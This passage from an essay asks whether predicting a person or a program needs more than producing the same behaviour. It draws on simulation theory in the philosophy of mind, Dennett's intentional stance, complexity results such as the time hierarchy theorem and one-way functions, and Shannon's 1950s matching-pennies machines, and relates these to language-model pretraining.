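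The reviewer who suspected a motte-and-bailey also objected to the title. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes what these systems are, but the argument shows only that engineers train them on a prediction task. The reviewer considered it an open question whether the trained system is best described as a predictor. Another commenter pointed out that people use "GPT" for both the network and the process of generating text with it. This commenter thought "simulator" was a good name for the process, although Yudkowsky ends the post by saying that GPTs are not simulators. Reading the post as a claim about what training rewards does not justify the title, because a system trained to predict does not necessarily become a predictor.

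### One word under four standards

In the "mongo" example, the answer depends on the standard, the evidence and the resources chosen. In the table, calibrated odds are probabilities that match how often things happen, so about 1% of the words given a 1% chance turn up. The last row uses Shannon's identical twin and assumes the twin is also in the same state as the speaker.

| Standard | Evidence | Resources | Compared with making up the word |
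|---|---|---|---|
| Typical behaviour: any nonsense word in her style | Her first three words | A moment's thought | About as easy |
| Calibrated odds for the possible words | Her first three words and many other made-up words | Time to learn from the examples, then little for each forecast | Takes more data and learning, but the forecast itself can be quick |
| The exact act: a 20% chance for "mongo" | Her first three words and everything she has posted | Enough time and skill to search it all for clues | Much harder, and impossible by anything but luck if she left no clues |
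| The exact act: near certainty | A twin in the same state, given the same request | The same thought that she used | No harder, because the twin does the same task |

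## The case that prediction is cheap

Shannon's imaginary twin predicts the guesser by doing the same task. In the 1980s, several philosophers argued that people routinely predict one another in roughly this way, using their own minds as models of the other person's. If so, anyone who can decide what to do already has most of what they need to predict what others will decide.

Before 1986, most philosophers and psychologists assumed that people predict each other by applying largely unconscious knowledge about how minds work, a view known as theory-theory. One law that people supposedly know is that anyone who wants something, and believes that a certain action will get it, will decide on that action, other things being equal. In 1986, Robert Gordon's *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* proposed a rival view, simulation theory. Alvin Goldman took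 up the idea in 1989 and developed it most fully in *Simulating Minds* (2006).

### Running one's own mind on borrowed beliefs

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) concerns a man called Frank, who is standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside, so he decides to go in. According to simulation theorists, someone who wants to predict this goes through roughly these steps:

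1. The predictor works out what Frank wants and believes.
2. He pretends to want and believe the same things, and keeps his own wishes out of it (he may hate beer).
3. He lets his own decision-making run on the pretended states, and it produces a decision to go in.
4. He stays where he is, because the pretended decision has no connection to the systems that control his actions.
5. He recognises the result as a decision and attributes it to Frank.

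Much of this may happen without the predictor noticing. Goldman thinks the last step requires looking inward to see what kind of mental state the simulation has produced, but Gordon thinks it doesn't. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. A predictor who imagines being Tom only has to ask whether Fido enjoys watching television, and the answer from Tom's point of view is what Tom believes.

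Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, reject simulation theory but explain it well with an analogy to testing an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave by calculating from aerodynamics or by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel. Imagining the model in the tunnel wouldn't help unless she already knew a good deal about planes. People predicting other people have an advantage, because each of them has a real human mind to experiment on. The method works if the predictor's decision-making resembles the target's and the pretended beliefs and desires are close to the target's own.

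Simulation gives the predictor one term in the formula for the best forecast, the probability of the act given the target's state and situation. The predictor still needs evidence about that state and situation, because he cannot learn that Frank is thirsty by running his own decision-making.

Stich and Nichols give the example of a stranger in a restaurant who addresses a woman in a foreign language. He may want to ask her a question and think she speaks only that language, or he may want to impress her or make her laugh. Her own decision-making would produce the same behaviour from any of these motives, so she can't identify his by simulation alone. If she knows that he is a dour man, she can rule out the joke. Goldman and Gordon suggest that people choose among the remaining explanations by attributing whatever beliefs would be most natural for themselves. The predictor therefore relies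 on being like the target both in guessing what the target believes and in working out what follows from those beliefs.

Research on disgust gives some evidence that people reuse their own minds in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 brain-scanning experiment in which people watched films of disgusted faces and then inhaled foul smells. The same small region of the brain responded to both. People with Huntington's disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they still know what disgust is and can recognise it from other visual cues. This suggests that people use both their own disgust and their knowledge about disgust to recognise it in others. These findings are less direct evidence about predicting choices, which depend on beliefs as well as feelings.

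### What simulation saves

Anyone who predicts people with a theory has to acquire the theory, store it and apply it. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon asks why a brain would do all this when it could use itself as a stand-in for other brains.

People expect a walker to step around a puddle, and they could infer this from a general rule that people avoid puddles. Gordon doubts that he learned such a rule by watching people, and thinks he believes it because he would avoid puddles himself. He then asks whether a hundred-metre runner would go around a puddle on the track or straight through it. He knows no rule for this case, so he imagines wanting both to avoid the puddle and to avoid losing time. His prediction then depends on the details of the situation, including whether it is a practice run or a real race.

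Gordon compares simulation to video compression. Successive frames of a film are usually almost identical, so a compression program can predict that the next frame will be the same as the last and store only the differences. In the same way, a person can start by assuming that others see and want the same things he does, and correct that assumption only where it is wrong.

These corrections take the most effort. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wonders how an acquaintance will vote. He thinks one candidate is obviously better, so he at first expects her to vote for that candidate. Then he remembers things she has said and the way she dresses, and tries to imagine choosing as a person like that would. He has to work to suppress his own preferences. Simulation is therefore easiest when the predictor and the target are alike.

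Simulation mainly spares the predictor from having to study how people make decisions. He still needs as much information about Frank as he would otherwise. Each prediction takes about as much computation as Frank used to decide, plus whatever it takes to pretend and to correct. If the predictor can't tell which of five moods Frank is in, he may have to run five simulations to predict one decision. So simulation makes prediction easier in that it requires little that people don't already have, but a careful simulation can still take more thought than the act it predicts.

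### Which beliefs matter

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, defends simulation for a reason that has less to do with saving effort. She accepts that people may know general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But these truths aren't enough to predict what a particular person will do, given everything that person believes and wants. Heal argues that a predictor also has to think through the contents of those beliefs himself.

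Suppose a woman hears that the bridge on her way to work is closed, and a neighbour wonders whether she will take the train instead. She believes that the train stops near her office, that today is a public holiday, that the trains are green, and thousands of other things. The holiday matters here and the colour doesn't, though it would if she had to spot her train at a busy station. A theory that predicted her behaviour would need to specify which of her beliefs bear on each question that might come up. The neighbour doesn't need such a theory, because if he thinks about how to get to work, the holiday will probably occur to him.

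Researchers in artificial intelligence met a similar difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to write rules for what a reasoning machine can ignore. Heal points out that theory-theorists have to assume both that a compact solution exists and that ordinary people already know it unconsciously, having learned it as small children. She finds the second assumption remarkable, given how hard theorists have found these problems, but she does not claim to have proved such a theory impossible.

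Her argument is strong against a short list of psychological laws but weaker against a huge store of learned associations, which Stich and Nichols would also count as a theory. A neural network trained on enough examples might learn that holidays matter to commuters without anyone writing down a rule. But the store would have to cover nearly everything people think about, and learning it would take a lot of data. Someone who already knows about trains and holidays can use that knowledge to predict what other travellers will do.

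Heal thinks simulation works only in cases where one thought leads to another because the step makes sense. If a man knows that his friend wants sushi and that she believes she can order it from Yama Sushi, he can work out that she will call the restaurant. If he knows only that she has taken a certain drug, he can't work out how she will feel by imagining that he has taken it. He has to know what the drug does.

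### The cost of pretending

Goldman argued that if people really used psychological laws all the time, philosophers should have been able to state them. Stich and Nichols reply that nobody has written a complete grammar of any natural language either, although speakers can tell which sentences are grammatical. Goldman and Gordon also doubted that small children could learn a complicated theory of minds, but children seem to learn grammar even faster. These replies show that people can use complicated knowledge that nobody can state, which makes a theory of minds possible but doesn't show that people have one.

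Stich and Nichols also deny that simulation theory is simpler when both theories are considered in full. Barker explains why in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*. To simulate someone, a mind needs special mechanisms to run on pretended inputs without acting on the results, so nobody can say which theory is simpler until there are suitable computer models. Barker is sympathetic to simulation theory, and his version includes a "Disengaged Operation Mechanism" that separates the mind from its normal inputs and outputs, handles the pretended states and assigns the result to the right person.

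Simplicity therefore does not decide between the theories, but people may need much of this extra machinery anyway. Someone who wonders what she would do if there were a burglar in the basement has to reason from a belief she doesn't hold, and must not run for the door when she reaches a decision. If people use the same machinery to plan for themselves and to predict others, predicting others requires only some additional machinery. This machinery also doesn't have to grow with the number of topics, whereas a theory detailed enough to answer Heal would.

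The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that people might make their own decisions by applying an unconscious theory of how to decide. If they then predicted others by running the same process on pretend beliefs, they would be both using a theory and simulating. Stich and Nichols agree that simulation theory would then be right. The economy argument would also hold, because people would not need a second theory for predicting others.

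Heal shows how hard it is to draw the line between simulation and theory. She imagines disconnecting her own heart and experimenting on it. To predict somebody's heart rate after three flights of stairs, she gives her heart the corresponding inputs and gets 120 beats a minute. On a loose definition of unconscious knowledge, she now has a theory of hearts, stored as a heart. But she has not had to learn any physiology, and that matters more to how hard prediction is than whether her heart counts as a theory. The word "simulation" is also unclear. In 1997 Stich and Nichols proposed retiring it because it covers too many different processes, and according to *Rethinking Co-cognition*, Heal agrees.

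### Mistakes that simulation would not make

In *Against simulation*, the psychologist Rebecca Saxe (2005) argues that people's mistakes about each other reveal how they make their predictions. Her first example is an inner tube that slides down a spiral waterslide ending a foot above a pool. Many people expect the tube to keep curving through the air after it leaves the slide. If they had tested this with a small model, their mistakes would scatter on both sides of the right answer. Instead, almost everyone who gets it wrong expects the tube to curve the same way as the slide, which suggests that they are applying a false theory of motion. Saxe finds similar one-sided mistakes when people predict other people.

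In one experiment, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes of beads. The round dish held red and green beads, and the square dish held only yellow ones. The experimenter moved a bead from the round dish into a bag under cover, and only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. If they had simulated the adult correctly, they would have said the adult didn't know. If they had failed to set aside their own knowledge, they would have said green. Saxe concludes that they were applying a false rule, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

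Another experiment tested whether three-year-olds understand how people find things out. The children could look at and touch pairs of objects. Some pairs differed only in feel, such as a cup of warm water and a cup of cold water, and others only in appearance, such as a clean sock and a dirty one. One puppet could see but not touch, and the other wore a blindfold and could only touch. The children did no better than chance at saying which puppet could find out what, even though they acted out each puppet's action. They had the same senses as the puppets were supposed to have, but apparently believed that any contact with an object reveals everything about it.

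Adults make one-sided mistakes too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and to predict each other's answers. On average, people claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias. If the husbands and wives had predicted each other by running their own minds on the same question, they should have expected answers as even-handed as their own.

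More often, Saxe says, people overestimate how rational others are. She thinks this explains why readers find some famous psychology experiments so surprising. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, for example, ordinary people went on giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The results would not surprise readers who could accurately simulate these people.

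Simulationists usually answer that people simulate correctly but start from the wrong inputs. This explains some mistakes well. For example, people often assume that others share their knowledge, as we would expect if they had trouble setting it aside. Wrong inputs may also explain why Milgram's results surprise people. Someone reading about the experiment at home may not imagine the pressure of having the experimenter in the room, and so may simulate the wrong situation.

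Saxe accepts the explanation for the mistakes about knowledge, but not for the beads. If the children used wrong inputs, simulationists still have to explain why those inputs always led to the other colour in the round dish. The married couples raise the same problem. A husband could reach the wrong prediction by pretending to be a little vain, but then he already believes that his wife is vain, or that people in general are. That belief would be part of a theory, and the simulation would only work out its consequences.

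Many researchers now accept a mixture of both views. In one version Saxe describes, people use a theory of minds to choose the inputs to a simulation and correct it. Nichols and Stich later suggested that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe disagrees, because simplified theories usually give right answers too. Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Saxe later modelled how people infer someone's goals from their actions, assuming that people have a theory of planning. Gordon points out that the three acknowledged their data fit just as well with people running their own planning in reverse.

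*Prediction Error Minimization as a Framework for Social Cognition Research* (de Bruin and Michael, 2018) reports a consensus that neither theory can explain everything by itself. Gordon still defends simulation theory, most recently in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025). On a mixed account, prediction is harder than it would be with pure simulation, because people have to learn at least some facts about minds. It is still easier than it would be with a complete theory, because people can use their own minds for much of the reasoning.

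### Treating people as rational

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given where it is and what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want. The prediction is that the agent will do whatever serves those wants best if those beliefs are true. This doesn't require copying the agent's mind or knowing how it works inside, so the method can also be used on a chess computer.

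Dennett uses a telephone call to show how much calculation a predictor can avoid. An onlooker hears a woman talking to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The onlooker can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Dennett then imagines a Martian who knows all of physics but has never thought of people as having beliefs and desires. The Martian could predict the same events only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, so he would find the onlooker's success inexplicable.

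A test that psychologists often give to children shows how close this is to the other methods. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. Most children of four or five correctly predict that she will look in the basket. Barker describes three ways in which a child could arrive at this answer:

| Method | How the child gets to "in the basket" | What the child needs |
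|---|---|---|
| Theory | People look for things where they believe them to be, and Sally believes that the marble is in the basket | A law about people |
| Simulation | The child pretends to be Sally and decides where to look | A mind like Sally's |
| Intentional stance | A rational agent in Sally's position would look in the basket | An idea of what is rational |

All three methods give the same answer, so getting it right does not reveal which one the child used.

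The intentional stance fails when people are not rational in the expected way. For example, a predictor who treats the pupil with the faulty subtraction rule as rational will expect him to get the right answer. Quirks cause the same problem. A man who always takes the longer way home because he once had an accident on the shorter one will surprise anyone who knows only where he lives. The predictor could include the accident among the beliefs he attributes to the man, but only after finding out about it.

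The method is also little help in predicting a choice between equally sensible actions. If two cafés are equally good and equally near, it can predict that Frank will get a beer but not where. "Mongo" is an extreme example, because a rational agent who has to make up a word has no reason to prefer it to "tessible". Dennett admitted that the method cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech. But one can often be confident that the trader won't buy shares in a certain industry today, or that the politician will side with the unions.

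Some predictions don't require thinking about reasons. De Bruin and Michael note that social norms make it very unlikely that people will run up to strangers and kiss them. Knowing which side of the road a country drives on is enough to predict which side millions of drivers will use. Such rules have exceptions, which someone who imagines the situation may notice, but the driving rule holds for most drivers on most days.

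### Likeness and detail

Dennett thought that simulating something was a way of applying a theory about it. He wrote that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have somebody else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are very similar to the person simulating them, so a similar process can run in both. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that the predictor then has to know that people are alike, which is a small theory. But a method can depend on a fact that its user doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to salt, which dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without having any knowledge of chemistry.

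Simulating a person takes little effort only to the extent that the predictor and the target are alike in the ways that matter, and two people are not always alike enough. A beginner who tries to predict a chess champion's move by imagining what he would play in her position will usually come up with a beginner's move. A sober person who imagines being drunk is still reasoning with a sober mind. Whether a language model is enough like a person to use this shortcut is a separate question.

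Even a mind much like the target's may predict only what is typical. Someone who tries to guess the target's fourth made-up word by making one up himself will probably get it wrong, because the two minds are similar but in different states.

The other way to make prediction cheap is to ask about less. Suppose a woman greets her neighbour on 95% of mornings and otherwise says nothing. When she greets him, she picks one of sixteen phrases at random. A predictor who only has to say whether she will greet the neighbour faces an entropy floor of about 0.29 bits, and can reach it just by knowing how often she does. A predictor who has to give the exact words faces a floor of about 4.09 bits. In general, if $Z$ is a coarse description of the act $Y$, such as whether she greets him at all, then

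$$H(Y \mid E) = H(Z \mid E) + H(Y \mid Z, E)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what kind of act it will be, and the second is the uncertainty about the details. Dennett's onlooker can ignore the second term because he doesn't have to predict details such as which tie the boss will wear, but a language model in pretraining has to account for both because its score depends on the exact words.

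## How much computation a prediction needs

How much computation a prediction needs depends mainly on what the predictor knows about the target's state and on how detailed the prediction must be. Dennett's onlooker needs almost no calculation to predict that the car and the bottle of wine will arrive, while his Martian has to follow every particle. Computer scientists have proved exact results about this for machines, and how far those results apply to people depends on which of their assumptions also hold for people.

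### Running the process

A predictor that knows the rules of a process and its complete present state can compute each stage in turn until it reaches the one it wants. This is step-by-step simulation. (Simulation theorists mean something different, because their predictor doesn't have the target's state and uses his own mind as a stand-in.)

Theorists usually measure how much computation a task needs with Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on one or more endless tapes, one square at a time. A universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description of it, but it has a fixed number of tapes, and the machine it simulates may have more.

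*On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) showed that a machine with one tape can repeat $T$ steps of a machine with several tapes in about $T^2$ steps. *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) showed that a machine with two tapes can do this in about $T \log T$ steps. For a computation of a billion steps, the two-tape machine takes about 30 billion steps and the one-tape machine about a billion billion, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the machine being imitated.

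Hennie and Stearns's simulator stores all the other machine's tapes on one tape, as parallel tracks. When the other machine moves a reading head, the simulator slides that track, so the next symbol to be read is always in the same place. Sliding a whole track at every step would bring the total back to about $T^2$ moves. Hennie and Stearns therefore divided each track into areas that double in size with distance from the centre, and left spare room in them, so that most slides affect only the small areas near the centre. An area of eight squares, for example, has to be rearranged only about once in eight steps. Each size of area therefore takes roughly $T$ moves in total, and there are about $\log T$ sizes, so the whole simulation takes roughly $T \log T$ moves.

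When the predictor knows the target's rules and full state, predicting an act takes only slightly more computation than producing it. But the forecast has to arrive before the act, so if the simulation takes 30 times as many steps as the target, the predictor needs hardware more than 30 times as fast.

### Why there is no general shortcut

A predictor might hope to get the answer without going through all the steps. Suppose somebody claims to have a program, P, that can forecast the yes-or-no answer of any program that finishes within $T$ steps, and that P never needs more than $T/2$ steps. A sceptic can write a new program that asks P what the new program itself will answer, then gives the opposite answer. For large $T$ this takes $T/2$ steps and a few more, so the new program finishes in time and P is wrong about it. P therefore cannot do what its owner claims. (People can sometimes defy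 a forecast in a similar way, if they know what it is.)

The time hierarchy theorem is a formal result of this kind. Hennie and Stearns proved that if

$$\frac{T(n)\log T(n)}{U(n)} \to 0$$

as the input length $n$ grows, then some function can be computed within $U(n)$ steps but not within $T(n)$ steps. For example, some questions that a machine can answer in $n^3$ steps have no method that always answers them in $n^2$. The earlier theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns could not establish this, because it required $T(n)^2/U(n)$ to shrink to zero. Cheaper simulation gave a sharper theorem because the proof uses a machine that simulates other machines and then disagrees with them.

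These results rule out a method that is much faster for every program, but not shortcuts for particular programs. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time performs about a million additions, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. The time hierarchy theorem also applies to inputs of unlimited length and methods that must always be right, whereas a predictor of one person has to answer only a limited number of questions and can get some of them wrong.

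### Irreducible systems

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, made a stronger claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behaviour using much less computation than the systems themselves perform. His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines the next row from the colours of neighbouring cells.

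Two of these rules show why each system needs its own argument. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the row before. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle, with odd numbers black and even numbers white. Entry $k$ in row $n$ is black exactly when $n$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ has one. For a cell in row 1,000,000, this means comparing 20 binary digits instead of computing a million rows.

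Rule 30 looks just as simple. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, its centre column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the $n$th cell of that column requires effort that grows at least in proportion to $n$, so he still considered the irreducibility of his best-known example an open question.

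Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 can carry out any computation. Therefore, no method can give very large shortcuts for every starting pattern of rule 110, though a method may still give one for a particular pattern. For most individual systems, irreducibility is a conjecture, and the main evidence is that people have looked for a shortcut without finding one.

An irreducible system can still have predictable features. The centre column of rule 30 appears to be about half black, so a predictor can forecast the share of black cells in a long stretch without computing any of the cells. If human thought is irreducible, it follows only that predicting it exactly takes about as much computation as the thought itself. Exact prediction would then be about as hard as thinking the thought, not harder, though simulating a brain on a computer could take far more resources than the brain uses.

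### When part of the state is secret

A predictor that knows all the rules but not the state can need much more computation, a point Yudkowsky makes using hashes. Suppose a writer tosses a coin 40 times and records the results as 40 bits. She runs a standard hash function on them once, prints the 256-bit hash, and then prints the 40 bits. A predictor reads the hash and has to forecast the bits.

The hash almost certainly leaves only one possible answer. There are $2^{40}$ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, and the chance that any of the others gives the same hash is about $2^{-216}$, or 1 in $10^{65}$. The entropy floor is therefore practically zero. But if the hash function has no weakness, the predictor can do no better than hash one sequence after another until it finds a match. On average this takes about

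$$2^{39} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{11}$$

trials, compared with the writer's single run. At a billion trials a second, the search takes about nine minutes. If she had tossed the coin 128 times, it would take more than $10^{21}$ years, while her own work would hardly change.

A partial search helps very little. If the predictor tests a fraction $f$ of the sequences and, failing to find a match, gives the rest equal probability, its average loss in bits is

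$$(1-f)\,\bigl(40 + \log_2(1-f)\bigr)$$

Testing a thousandth of the sequences (about 1.1 billion) lowers the average loss from 40 bits to 39.96, and testing half of them lowers it to 19.5.

Tom Shlomi extended the idea in a comment on Yudkowsky's post by imagining texts that give a logic circuit's output before its input. A perfect predictor of such texts would have to find inputs that produce given outputs, and could therefore quickly solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi thought no real language model would learn to do this, because of limits on training methods and hardware rather than any limit set by the training score.

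### Functions that are hard to reverse

Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Any practical method that receives $f(x)$ for a randomly chosen $x$ must have only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. Reversing the function must be hard for typical inputs, because a cipher that was secure for only one message in a million would be useless.

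The claim that predicting can be vastly harder than producing depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Online banking relies on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, but this is also unproven.

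In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali showed how to use this kind of difficulty to produce a long sequence of unpredictable bits from a short secret seed. Their pseudorandom generator works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large prime $p$ and a suitable base $g$, both of which can be public, and a secret starting number $x$.
2. Compute the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by $p$, and make this the new $x$.
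3. Output 1 if the new $x$ is in the lower half of the range from 1 to $p-1$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With $p = 11$, $g = 2$ and a starting number of 5, the remainders are 10, 1, 2, 4 and then 5 again, and the output is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Anyone could break a generator this small. With primes hundreds of digits long, guessing the next bit noticeably better than chance would require a practical way to recover an exponent from its remainder, and nobody knows one for an ordinary computer.

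Cryptographers call this property next-bit unpredictability. For every practical method $A$ and every position $i$,

$$\Pr\bigl[A(b_1, \ldots, b_i) = b_{i+1}\bigr] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Andrew Yao proved, also in 1982, that a generator with this property passes every practical test of randomness. Suppose some test could tell $m$ generated bits from $m$ coin tosses. Start with a string of coin tosses and replace them with generated bits one at a time, from left to right. The test must react to at least one of these $m$ replacements, and a predictor can use that reaction to guess the corresponding bit better than chance. So if nobody can guess the next bit, no such test exists.

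### Producing an outcome and computing its probability

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Michael Kearns and colleagues studied the difference between generating outcomes and evaluating their probabilities. Suppose a generator $G$ turns $n$ random bits, $r$, into an outcome. The probability of a particular outcome $y$ is the share of all possible inputs that produce it:

$$D(y) = \frac{\text{number of inputs } r \text{ with } G(r) = y}{2^n}$$

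Running $G$ once produces an outcome, but finding a probability directly from this formula requires going through $2^n$ inputs. Often there is a shortcut. For example, we can find the chance that two dice add up to 7 without rolling them. Six of the 36 combinations add up to 7, so the chance is 6/36.

No efficient program can compute the probability that a secure pseudorandom generator will output a given string. Such a program would assign zero to any string that no seed produces, which includes nearly every string of coin tosses, so it could distinguish generated strings from random ones. By definition, no efficient program can do this for a secure generator. If one-way functions exist, so do secure generators, and some outcomes are therefore easy to produce even though nobody can feasibly compute their probabilities.

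An author resembles a generator, because she writes a sentence without calculating its probability. Pretraining requires a language model to act as an evaluator, because multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Evaluating can in principle take enormously more computation than generating, but how much more it takes for ordinary sentences depends on how people choose their words.

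### Whether people resemble ciphers

People have hidden states, and they can make themselves unpredictable when they want to. For example, someone can choose a password with dice or let encryption software write her messages. Predicting her exact keystrokes is then the same problem as breaking a code, but most of the difficulty comes from the dice or the software.

Partial information seems to be much more useful for predicting ordinary behaviour than for predicting the output of a good hash function. Changing one bit of a hash function's input changes about half the bits of its output, so an almost correct guess about the input is no help. People in nearly the same mood usually behave in similar ways, so a friend who knows that someone is tired can predict a short reply without knowing what kept them awake. Partial evidence also helped the people who guessed letters in Shannon's experiment.

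Some human acts may stay unpredictable however much evidence and thought go into predicting them. If a person's choices look random to every predictor so far, they may be random, or they may follow a rule that nobody has the computing power to find. By Yao's theorem, no practical test can tell a secure pseudorandom sequence from a random one. So we can't tell from the failure of today's predictors on some human choices whether a more powerful computer would do better. But it would be strange if brains regularly produced secure pseudorandom sequences by accident, since cryptographers find them hard to design and people are poor at producing random sequences even when they try.

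### Machines that guessed heads or tails

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine that exploited this weakness. The machines played matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent.

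Hagelbarger's motive was partly commercial. The abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents the machine as a step towards computers that adjust to changing conditions, which might be useful to a telephone company with many different customers. In a 1953 memo, Shannon compares his own machine with the boy in Edgar Allan Poe's *The Purloined Letter*, who wins a guessing game by reading his opponents. Shannon describes the machine as closer to Poe's method than to John von Neumann's game theory, in a passage quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*.

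Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, describe how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or changed it, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter and a record of its last two results, and it used them as follows:

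1. Find the counter for the present situation. A positive number means that repeating its last choice would usually have won there, and a negative number means that changing would have.
2. If the machine won on both of its last two plays in this situation, follow the counter.
3. If it won only one of them, follow the counter with odds of three to one.
4. If it lost both, choose at random.
5. After the play, move the counter one step up if repeating would have won, or one step down if changing would have.

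The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so that old plays would not outweigh recent ones for long.

Shannon simplified the design and based the eight situations on the player's behaviour instead of the machine's. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his full list. In one situation, the player loses, changes her choice and loses again. If she changed again both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that she will change again and plays to match. If she changed once and repeated once, it chooses at random. The machine needs only two bits of memory for each situation, or 16 bits in all.

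A short calculation shows how much even this can achieve. Suppose that in every situation a player changes her choice 70% of the time, independently of what she did before. Her last two acts in a given situation will both have been changes 49% of the time, and the machine will then be right with probability 0.7. They will both have been repeats 9% of the time, and it will be right with probability 0.3. In the remaining 42% of cases it guesses. Its chance of winning a play is

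$$0.49 \times 0.7 + 0.09 \times 0.3 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

A predictor that kept longer records would learn to always expect a change and would win 70% of the time. Neither predictor would have an advantage over a player who tossed a coin.

The engineers also connected the two machines through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. He told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that his stripped-down version had outsmarted a "more conservative and pompous design". Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, and added a program of their own that searches the opponent's whole history for the longest recent pattern that has occurred before. They ran ten games for each pairing:

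| Winner and loser | Average score after 100 plays | Average score after 200 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's machine against Hagelbarger's | 55.8 to 44.2 | 112.8 to 87.2 |
| Pattern program against Hagelbarger's machine | 54.6 to 45.4 | 112.6 to 87.4 |
| Pattern program against Shannon's machine | 57.3 to 42.7 | 113.7 to 86.3 |

After 50 plays, Hagelbarger's machine was ahead of Shannon's in three games out of ten, but it lost all ten. Guessing machines need time to collect evidence. But these scores come from machines playing each other, and a machine that switches in regular ways may be easier to exploit than a person.

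The evidence about human opponents is less exact. Breazu and colleagues report that their program usually beat the people who tried it, but give no scores because they had too few games for reliable figures. Poole's *Book review*, citing William Poundstone's book on prediction, reports that Shannon's machine beat all comers. According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), the only exception Poundstone knew of was Shannon himself. A player who keeps track of the machine's memory can work out when it will follow a pattern, and then do the opposite.

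In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes asking students to press the "f" and "d" keys as randomly as they could while his simple program predicted the next key. The program used a crude statistical model of people's patterns, such as alternating too often, and was right 70% to 80% of the time. It was right only half the time with one student, who said he "just used his free will". Aaronson couldn't beat the program himself, although he knew exactly how it worked.

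Such programs are far simpler than the people they predict, and they succeed because they only have to predict which of two keys a person will press next. Their predictions still leave most of the uncertainty. If a program is right 75% of the time and assigns a 75% probability to each guess, its average log loss is 0.81 bits per key press, compared with 1 bit for pure guessing. That is enough to win the game easily, even though the program contains almost no information about why anyone presses a key.

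### Whether a predictor must contain a model

sbenthall (2014) argued in the discussion post *prediction and capacity to represent* that predicting an agent requires the ability to represent its internal structure. A reader replied that people can know when birds will migrate without knowing anything about the birds' insides. Another reader, Wes_W, said his car rarely surprised him, although he could not build or repair one. He knew what the pedals did and needed an expert only for unusual faults.

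Richard Kennaway objected that anyone who interacts with an agent needs to know what causes what, not just what tends to occur together. ChristianKl answered that a predictor could know how an agent responds to each input without knowing how it works inside. That seems right for familiar inputs, but somebody who knows only how a car normally responds cannot foresee much once a part breaks.

A theorem from control theory appears to support sbenthall. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep an outcome steady. If the title is true and also applies to predictors, even Shannon's 16 bits must contain some kind of model of the player.

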